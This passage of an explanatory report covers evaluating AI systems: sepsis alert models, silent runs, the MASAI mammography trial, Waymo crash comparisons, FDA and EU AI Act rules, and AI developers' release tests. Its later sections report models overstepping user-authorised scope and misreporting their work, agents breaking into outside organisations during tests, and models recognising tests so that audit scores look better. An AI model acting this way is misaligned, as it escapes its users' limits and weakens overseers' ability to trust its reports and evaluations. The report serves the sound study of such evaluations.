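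Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, this time in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 at the same hospitals.

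| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Even with a good AUC, the alerts would create a lot of work for staff. At MetroHealth, which had the best AUC, staff would have to check or silence 21 alerts to catch one case in the next 12 hours. The right threshold also varied by site. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

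The last row of the table also shows that the 60% sensitivity covers only some of the sepsis patients. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. Of every 100 sepsis patients at Michigan, they excluded 30. The model caught 42 of the other 70, so its sensitivity among all 100 was about 42%.

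Wong and colleagues also point out that the alerts may have influenced the results. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt both orders. Such prompting would make the new version look more accurate, and might also favour it over the old version, whose scores nobody saw. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, so the effect was probably not large, but the surest way to avoid it is to hide the predictions from clinicians.

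### Silent running

In 2024, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested in this way a model that predicts how long a child with a heart condition will stay in hospital. Staff could easily make a prediction come true by planning for it. For six months, the hospital ran the model on all 1,052 admissions to its heart services and stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a month-by-month comparison of the predictions with the actual stays. With about 175 admissions a month, only a fairly large drop in accuracy would have stood out from chance variation.

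*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a test closer to the pneumonia classifier. A hospital trust in England's National Health Service ran an AI system on live patients' chest X-rays, hid its output from radiologists and reviewed it afterwards. The trust used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. Because radiologists never saw the output, they could not rely on it too heavily.

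A silent run can catch faults in the live data that an external validation on archived records misses, because those records are complete and tidy by the time researchers open them. On the ward, the patient's age may be missing when the X-ray arrives, or the portable machine may save its images in a format that the classifier cannot read. The hospital could also use a silent run to measure the classifier's accuracy on X-rays from the portable machine and on those taken at night, before its output could affect a patient.

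The silent run takes months and some staff time. It may also harm patients, because nobody will act on the classifier's prediction if it detects a pneumonia that the radiologist has missed. If the hospital reviews such disagreements every day to protect patients, the predictions begin to influence care and the run is no longer silent. A randomised trial is much more expensive, however, and *AI as an intervention* recommends silent runs to learn how a model behaves before starting a trial.

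A vendor's claim to have completed a "silent trial" may be weak evidence by itself. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for these trials and little agreement on what to call them or how to report them. A buyer should ask how many patients the trial covered, how the vendor determined the correct answers, and what result would have stopped the project. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial also cannot show whether a model saves pathologists time, because nobody uses the model's answers.

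### Use in the clinic

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, had performed about as well as specialists on archived photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses then used it at eleven clinics in Thailand. The researchers watched nurses photograph patients' eyes and interviewed them about their work.

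In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Google had designed it to reject blurred or dark images to avoid mistakes. But many clinics took the photographs in rooms that staff could not darken properly. A rejected photograph meant referring the patient to a specialist, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong, and some patients would have had to take time off work and travel a long way. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the patients to end up making an unnecessary trip.

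An accuracy score that covers only gradable photographs doesn't reflect these problems. Suppose a system rejects 21% of photographs and is right about 95% of the rest. It gives a correct answer for only 75% of all photographs. The study is several years old, and its figures are weak evidence about current systems, but a buyer can still ask how many cases a product rejects.

People may also decline to use the answers. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The article contrasts this with TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. A prospective study linked TREWS to lower mortality, and the article argues that involving these staff was a major reason for the better result. The two systems also differed in their training data, their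 definition of the predicted outcome and the support they had from their hospitals, so the contrast is weak evidence for that explanation.

Studies of a model in clinical use can reveal failures that a silent run cannot, such as unusable photographs, ignored alerts and queues. They take many hours of observation, and the model affects real patients during the study. Because these studies are usually small and have no comparison group, they rarely show whether the model makes patients healthier.

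### A randomised trial: breast screening in Sweden

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could safely replace some of these readings. The system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

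In a randomized trial, researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammography screening. Interim results showed that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, and a further analysis showed that it increased cancer detection by 29% without increasing false positives, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

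Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. This rate would have risen if the AI system had mainly found more harmless tumours while missing dangerous ones.

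The rate of interval cancers did not rise with AI support. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). In groups of about 53,000 women, that is roughly 82 cancers compared with 93. The trial's conclusion was "non-inferiority", meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse than standard screening by more than a margin set in advance.

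The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance, although AusDoc's headline says that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%". A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval from about 35% fewer interval cancers to about 18% more. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial also found 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, but that figure comes from even fewer cases. The well-supported result is that radiologists did much less reading without a clear increase in missed cancers. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

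Unlike the earlier stages, a randomised trial can show whether the model caused an improvement. If a hospital introduces a model and its patients then do better, the cause may be new staff, healthier patients or a mild winter. In MASAI, these influences affected both groups equally. The trial also tested the whole process from score to diagnosis, so nobody had to combine separate studies of the model and the radiologists.

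The trial required more than 100,000 women and a wait of up to two years after screening to count the missed cancers. Its result applies to one way of using one version of a product, Transpara 1.7.0, in one national programme. The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much from highlighting suspicious areas.

### Monitoring after release: sepsis alerts and driverless cars

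A model that passed every earlier test can still fail when the conditions of its use change. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. It adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a ward is short of staff.

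Driverless cars have produced the largest public record of an AI system in use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage and crashes. Its most recent peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Among the eleven crash types, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

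Waymo has since used the same methods to extend the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58).

This distance is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo drove nearly all of it after opening its service to the public, so these miles could not have informed the decision to release the cars. Waymo says that such comparisons are not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough, which it decides before release with a safety case.

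#### Choosing the human baseline

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report almost any contact with a driverless car to the federal government, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

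They judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met this standard or might have. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

For crashes with injuries, the two sources agree closely on the overall reduction, but not on the rates behind it.

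| Crashes with injuries per million miles | Teoh and colleagues, to 2024 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, all cities | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Reduction | 76% | 90% |

Waymo's figures for its own cars are higher because it counts every crash in which someone reported an injury, while Teoh and colleagues left out crashes they thought a person would not have reported. Waymo's figures for human drivers are also higher because it adds an estimate for injury crashes that drivers do not report and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous.

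Each source tries to treat the cars and the human drivers alike, which matters more than which rule it uses. Combining Waymo's 0.67 for San Francisco with the human rate of 1.27 from Teoh and colleagues would give a reduction of only 47%. The San Francisco rows also show that the answer for a buyer interested in a particular city depends more on the baseline than the overall figures suggest.

#### Criticisms of the comparison

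Many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to injure. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers driverless cars from all companies and examines crashes that caused a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes between human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers. Having nobody inside does spare people from injury, but it does not show that the car drives well.

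The crash descriptions raise a different doubt, because the companies write them. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model reached the same conclusion in only 7. Teoh and colleagues also relied on such descriptions, although people may read them more critically than a language model does. Their finding that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often is based on two crashes, and with four the reduction would have been 82%.

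Both comparisons use an average over all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That average is useful to a city that wants to know how Waymo's cars affect its current accident rate, but less useful to a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober, experienced taxi driver. Waymo says that public data do not allow a comparison with taxis.

Neither source provides much evidence about deaths. Human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, so Waymo's record of none is unsurprising. Waymo's later figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The results also apply only to Waymo, since other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate a rate. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present data system "isn't good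 enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

#### A fault that crash rates did not reveal

US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. By 1 December 2025, Waymo's cars had received 20 citations that school year for passing stopped buses in Austin, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). When CBS News asked for comment, Waymo pointed to its low rate of injuries. But an injury rate doesn't count illegal passes in which nobody is hurt, even if they are dangerous.

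Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November 2025. A year later, the federal road safety agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

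In one case, a remote assistant was at fault as well as the software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus. Testing the driving software alone could not have revealed the assistant's mistake.

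Monitoring after deployment can catch rare failures, changes in the environment and mistakes in how people and software work together that a trial is too small or too short to show. Relying on it also risks the most harm if something is wrong, because people on the road or in the ward are exposed to the danger while the evidence accumulates. A hospital that relies on monitoring needs to decide beforehand what it will count, including near misses, and who can switch the model off.

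### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft framework for judging whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. The draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers models that companies use to produce evidence about drugs. Its reasoning applies equally well to medical devices such as the pneumonia classifier, although the draft does not cover them.

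A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on the model's influence (how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence should be. The company plans its tests accordingly, carries them out, reports the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. If it is not, the company can gather more evidence or give the model less influence.

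In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial patients are at low risk and can go home instead of staying for observation. Nobody checks the prediction and a mistake could kill someone, so the model's influence and the consequences of an error are both high. In another example, a model checks how full a drug's vials are, but the manufacturer also tests a sample from each batch before selling it. An underfilled vial could still harm a patient, but the model has less influence because of the sample test.

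The hospital could apply the same reasoning to its classifier. A silent run and a few months of supervised use may be enough if a radiologist reads every X-ray first and the classifier only suggests a second look. The hospital would need far stronger evidence to use the same classifier, with the same 93% accuracy, to send patients home at night without anyone reading their X-rays.

The European Union's AI Act classes whole categories of AI system as "high-risk". Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in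 products that EU safety law already covers, which would normally include a diagnostic classifier.

Article 15 does not specify how accurate a system must be or require results from each buyer's site. The pneumonia vendor could therefore declare its 93% accuracy without showing how many cases the classifier misses. The declaration would mainly help a buyer compare local results with the stated figure and hold the vendor to it.

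Neither the FDA's draft nor Article 15 requires or recommends an alignment score. The draft recommends that companies describe a model's design, data and tests, which is different from explaining each of its answers. Other parts of the AI Act deal with explanations. Article 13 requires instructions that help users interpret the output and, where applicable, describe any features that help to explain it. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Under Article 86, people affected by certain high-risk systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision. None of these articles sets a standard for measuring whether an explanation is faithful.

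### Testing models that change every few months

The results of a trial like MASAI can seem useless if the vendor has replaced the model by the time they appear. Fan and colleagues found that test scores changed by an average of 8 points between successive generations of language models, so nobody can assume that an old result still holds.

One reply is that models in high-stakes uses do not have to change so quickly, because a hospital can write into its contract that no update takes effect without its consent. But a hospital that keeps an old version may miss improvements. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, more than 100 organisations were still using the first, which performed worse at all four health systems in the 2026 study.

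Part of a trial's result can also still apply after the software is updated. MASAI tested both a particular version of the software and a way of dividing work between it and radiologists. A new version will probably be safe in the same role if it finds at least as many of the cancers in the trial's stored mammograms as the old version did, including cancers that were only discovered later. This check takes days instead of years, but it is only valid if the developer did not use the stored images in training.

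The comparison should cover individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old pneumonia classifier missed 40 of 500 pneumonias and the new one misses 35, only 15 of which the old one also missed. The new version has a slightly better total, but it misses 20 pneumonias that the old one caught. Radiologists who have learned where the old classifier fails may not be looking for these, so they need to know about the change before they start using the new version.

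After such a comparison, the hospital could run the new version silently for a few weeks while the old one remains in use, then introduce it on one ward, and then everywhere. Waymo also expanded in stages, from 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. Staged release limits how many people a bad version can harm, but each stage has to be long enough for problems to appear. The different reductions in Phoenix and San Francisco suggest that success in one place may not carry over fully to another.

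Regulators have begun to allow for updates. FDA guidance from December 2024 lets the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes the provider planned and documented in its first assessment do not require a new assessment.

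A plan for the pneumonia classifier might allow the vendor to retrain it on images from new scanners. The new version would have to miss no more than 8% of pneumonias in a fresh sample of 500, and do no worse than the old one on images from the portable machine. If it failed either test, the hospital would keep the old version.

The plan should also list what would trigger a new test when the software has not changed, such as a new scanner, a different kind of patient or a sudden rise in alerts. Michigan's nurses noticed the extra sepsis alerts themselves, but a limit on the daily number might have prompted the hospital to act sooner. When an update is meant to fix a particular fault, the test has to reproduce that fault, since Waymo's overall crash rate, for example, could not have shown whether its cars now waited for school buses.

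Some changes in use still call for a new trial, even when the software barely changes. If the hospital wanted the classifier to clear X-rays without a radiologist reading them, its record as a second reader would be weak evidence of how well it would do alone, because the radiologists had been there to catch its mistakes.

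## How AI developers use test results in release decisions

A hospital can wait for a trial before it lets a diagnostic classifier work alone, but developers of general-purpose language models release new ones every few months and base those decisions largely on tests they run themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled one release because of such tests, and Anthropic went ahead with another. These case reports show what each company did and how it explained its decision, but not whether the decision was right. Nobody will find out how the withheld model would have behaved in public use, and the released model has been on sale for only a few weeks.

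### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. But it had become worse at "scope authorization", or keeping to what the user has allowed. Digital Trends reports that it could continue a task without asking for permission, and in some cases turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in telling users what it had done.

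The extra persistence may have caused some of the overstepping. If an agent has to book a scan and finds the calendar locked, it can give up, ask for access or use a colleague's account. A test that counts only finished tasks would give full marks for using the colleague's account. Inaccurate reporting makes the overstepping harder to catch, because users often depend on the agent's own description of its work.

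Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work to the user. The press accounts don't identify who made the decision. They also give no scores or threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results.

OpenAI had earlier released GPT-5.6 even though it reported in the model's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. OpenAI has not published a threshold, so outsiders can only guess why it decided differently about GPT-6.1 Astra. There may be good reasons. The decline in GPT-6.1 Astra may have been larger, and inaccurate reporting may have been the deciding factor. OpenAI may also have become stricter after July, when its agents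 left a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on the same behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A buyer who assumed the next version would keep this strength would have been wrong. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern with smaller models.

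OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline while it keeps refining the underlying model, Digital Trends reports. Meanwhile, it is building on the older GPT-6 Astra, and on 29 September it added an appendix to that model's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Separately, the company has stopped training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it has further precautions in place, because an agent in training reached a public chatbot when it was supposed to be offline. That agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

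### Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model had the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which the company calls its most comprehensive alignment test.

An automated audit uses AI models to test another AI model. Typically, one model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools, such as the contents of an email account. The model under test responds as it would in ordinary use. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for each behaviour of interest. According to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), the audit of Opus 5.5 had roughly 2,000 scenarios, and the model did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

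*Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The model scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, 1.05 for cooperating with misuse and 1.03 for going along with deception.

An average of 1.4, where 1 is a perfect score, can describe very different models. In 2,000 scenarios, one model might score 2 in 800, for minor lapses, and 1 in the rest, while another might score 10 in about 89 and 1 in the rest. A buyer would worry far more about the second model, and so has reason to ask for the number of high scores as well as the average. The average also depends on how much the judge notices.

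Opus 5.5 had "the best scores of any model" in the audit but did less well in some of Anthropic's other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, as an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, though these tests were run without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. It gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

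### How the audit relates to the "low" rating

The system card also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for Opus 5.5. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions. The ratings from the preceding months suggest that good audit scores did not produce this rating.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk of its most capable generally available model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low", and found nothing newly concerning in Opus 5. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The card for the next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raised the rating to "low". Anthropic said that recent disclosures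 about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Opus 5.5 then achieved the best audit scores so far, but the rating stayed at "low".

The rating got worse because of events outside the audit, and better audit scores did not restore it. This is sensible, because an average over simulated scenarios is weak evidence about rare disasters, and a single real breach may reveal more.

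The reasoning behind the rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It divides the argument into eight claims, among them that:

- models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly;
- the expected harm from known misalignment is low;
- severe misalignment that nobody has detected, and that affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely;
- safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts.

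Anthropic uses its alignment tests mainly to support the claim about undetected misalignment, and they are one of four kinds of evidence for it. The other three are experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and a review of how the company trained the models being assessed. Most of the argument would therefore depend on other evidence even if a model got a perfect audit score.

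The report's main argument covers Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2", and a separate section covers other models. Applying its conclusion to Opus 5.5 requires assuming that the newer model does not differ from those models in ways that matter. Good audit scores help support that assumption, as long as the model behaves in the audit as it would elsewhere.

### Models that recognise a test

A driver who spots a police car slows down, and a count of speeding drivers made from that car will be too low. Evaluation awareness, the tendency of models to recognise that they are in a test, can distort an audit in the same way. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in a share b of ordinary tasks, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of test scenarios. Then:

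Measured rate = (1 − r) × b

If the model oversteps in 1% of ordinary tasks but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of the tests, the audit will show a rate of 0.2%. If it recognises every test, the audit will show zero however badly the model behaves in use. The audit can also overstate the rate, because a model might break a rule in a scenario it takes for fiction but follow the rule when the consequences are real.

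*Automated Behavioral Audit* reports that evaluation awareness was about 30% higher in Mythos Preview than in the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all the safety scores improved. Some of that improvement could have come from the model recognising more tests. But a 30% relative rise could be from 10% of scenarios to 13%, or from 60% to 78%, and the second would make the scores far less reliable. According to the summary, the rise also had more to do with how the model worded its refusals than with a change in its reasoning, so the model may not have recognised many more tests than before.

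Testers can easily count the remarks in which a model says it may be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 has a section on estimating this unstated awareness. OpenAI counts something broader, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI separates this from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The distinction is useful because a model that notes "this may be a test" and then behaves as usual has not made the result less meaningful. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a low count of such remarks would not be very reassuring.

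Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks its staff had given Codex. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is better evidence about programming at OpenAI than results from invented scenarios would be, but it is weak evidence about tasks in a hospital. A few days after publishing the model's card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

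### Comparing predictions with what happens in use

A developer could check how well such tests predict behaviour by recording the rate of bad behaviour it expects before release and comparing it with the rate afterwards. For example, tests might predict 2 unauthorised actions per 10,000 tasks. If reviewers then checked a random sample of 50,000 tasks after release and found 30 unauthorised actions, the rate would be 6 per 10,000, three times the prediction. If the true rate stayed between two and four times the prediction over several releases, a buyer could correct for the error. If it varied from half the prediction to fifty times as much, the test would be of little use for estimating risk.

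OpenAI has some of what it needs for this comparison. The simulation predicts that GPT-6 Astra will get about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol on similar work, and the company monitors for misalignment whenever customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. To complete the comparison, it would have to run the same monitor on both models with similar users and estimate how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. Otherwise, a model that is better at hiding misbehaviour would look like one that misbehaves less.

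Existing tests can miss a problem altogether. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model it had trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

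Limited internal use exposed the failures before customers encountered them, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that gradual deployment works. But the new tests cover failures that staff had already seen, and a buyer can't tell from OpenAI's account how many other kinds of failure the tests still miss. To estimate that, the company would need to record unexpected failures over many releases.

### Using a score in a safety case

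A safety case shows which claims a score has to support and what else the release decision depends on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and Waymo uses one before it releases its cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most capable AI models to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which numbers its claims, has much the same form.

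Suppose the hospital wants a language-model agent to book follow-up appointments and update patients' records. The vendor supplies an alignment score for behaviour, where the standard is that the agent never changes a record without permission. In 3,000 simulated tasks, the judge found no violations. A safety case would need at least these two claims:

| | Claim about frequency | Claim about harm |
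|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent makes an unauthorised change in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | An unauthorised change will not harm a patient |
| Evidence | 3,000 simulated tasks without a violation | A trial in which nurses review every change before anyone acts on it |
| Assumption | The tasks resemble the hospital's, the judge notices violations, and the agent behaves as it would in use | Nurses go on reviewing changes carefully |
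| What would defeat it | Signs that the agent recognised the tests, or an update to the model | Nurses approving changes they have not read |

The score supports the claim about frequency by the rule of three, if the assumptions hold. It can't support the claim about harm, because it counts violations but doesn't measure their consequences. The hospital needs both claims. If the agent handles 500 tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean an unauthorised change every other day.

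Stating the assumptions also shows what to do if one of them fails. If the hospital learned that the agent had recognised 80% of the simulated tasks as tests, only 600 of them would count, and the upper bound would rise to 1 in 200, or two or three unauthorised changes a day. The hospital could run new tests on realistic tasks, or have an engineer block every change to a record until a nurse approves it. With the block, the safety case would depend much less on how the agent behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

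A safety case can still mislead if several of its claims share a weakness. Anthropic's report acknowledges, as a limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. That would make the tests for undetected misalignment less reliable, and might also weaken the tests of a model's ability to act covertly, since a model could hold back in both.

### Why one team set no release threshold

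In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a detailed set of scores for an agent at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. The agent searches the company's databases to answer questions about the business, such as why revenue changed. The researchers declined to turn the scores into a threshold, such as "release the agent if it scores at least 80%", although a threshold would make decisions easier for outsiders to check.

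Kolli and colleagues put 50 questions to two versions of the agent, three times each, and recorded every step of the 300 runs. For ten questions about finance, experts had specified which sources the agent should use, how it should analyse the data and what answer it should reach. Each check returned "yes" (1 point), "partial" (half a point), "no" (0) or "unknown". The average leaves out the unknowns, so the paper separately reports how many runs each check could score. An agent with nine "yes" results and one "no" would score 90%, but that score would mean much less if the other 40 runs were "unknown".

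Early refusals fell from 73% of runs with the "Fast" version to none with the "Reasoning" version, and answers based on real data rose from 21% to 73%. On one question about annual growth, the "Reasoning" version's revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the experts', but it had used the wrong table and had not split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project, a breakdown the experts required to explain the change. In its 30 finance runs, every answer looked complete and plausible, but it had used a non-standard source in 15 and skipped the required analysis in 27. On 41 of the 50 questions, it changed its choice of tables or its reading of the question from one run to the next.

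The errors are also hard to compare between versions because Fast used real data in only about 32 of its 150 runs and Reasoning in about 110 of its 150. Answers contradicted the agent's own data in 8 Fast runs and 11 Reasoning runs. If all the contradictions came from runs that used real data, the rates were 25% and 10%, and Reasoning was the safer version in those runs. Kolli and colleagues similarly note that Fast produced implausible figures less often partly because it gave fewer figures.

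They therefore use the scores to compare versions and decide what to repair. They say a company should check the scores against expert judgement before using them to block or approve a release. Experts would grade a sample of the recorded runs, and the company would compare their grades with the automatic ones. If the experts accepted 95% of the answers scoring above 0.9 but only 60% of those above 0.8, the company could choose the threshold according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

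The study is small, covers one company's agent, and has full expert answers only for finance. The experts did not measure how much they agreed with one another, so some of the "errors" may be differences of opinion. These are further reasons not to set a threshold yet. But the company must still decide whether to use the agent, and without a threshold it may decide by instinct. Until the scores have been checked, the company can reasonably use the agent for questions where an analyst reviews the answer.

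### Outside evaluators

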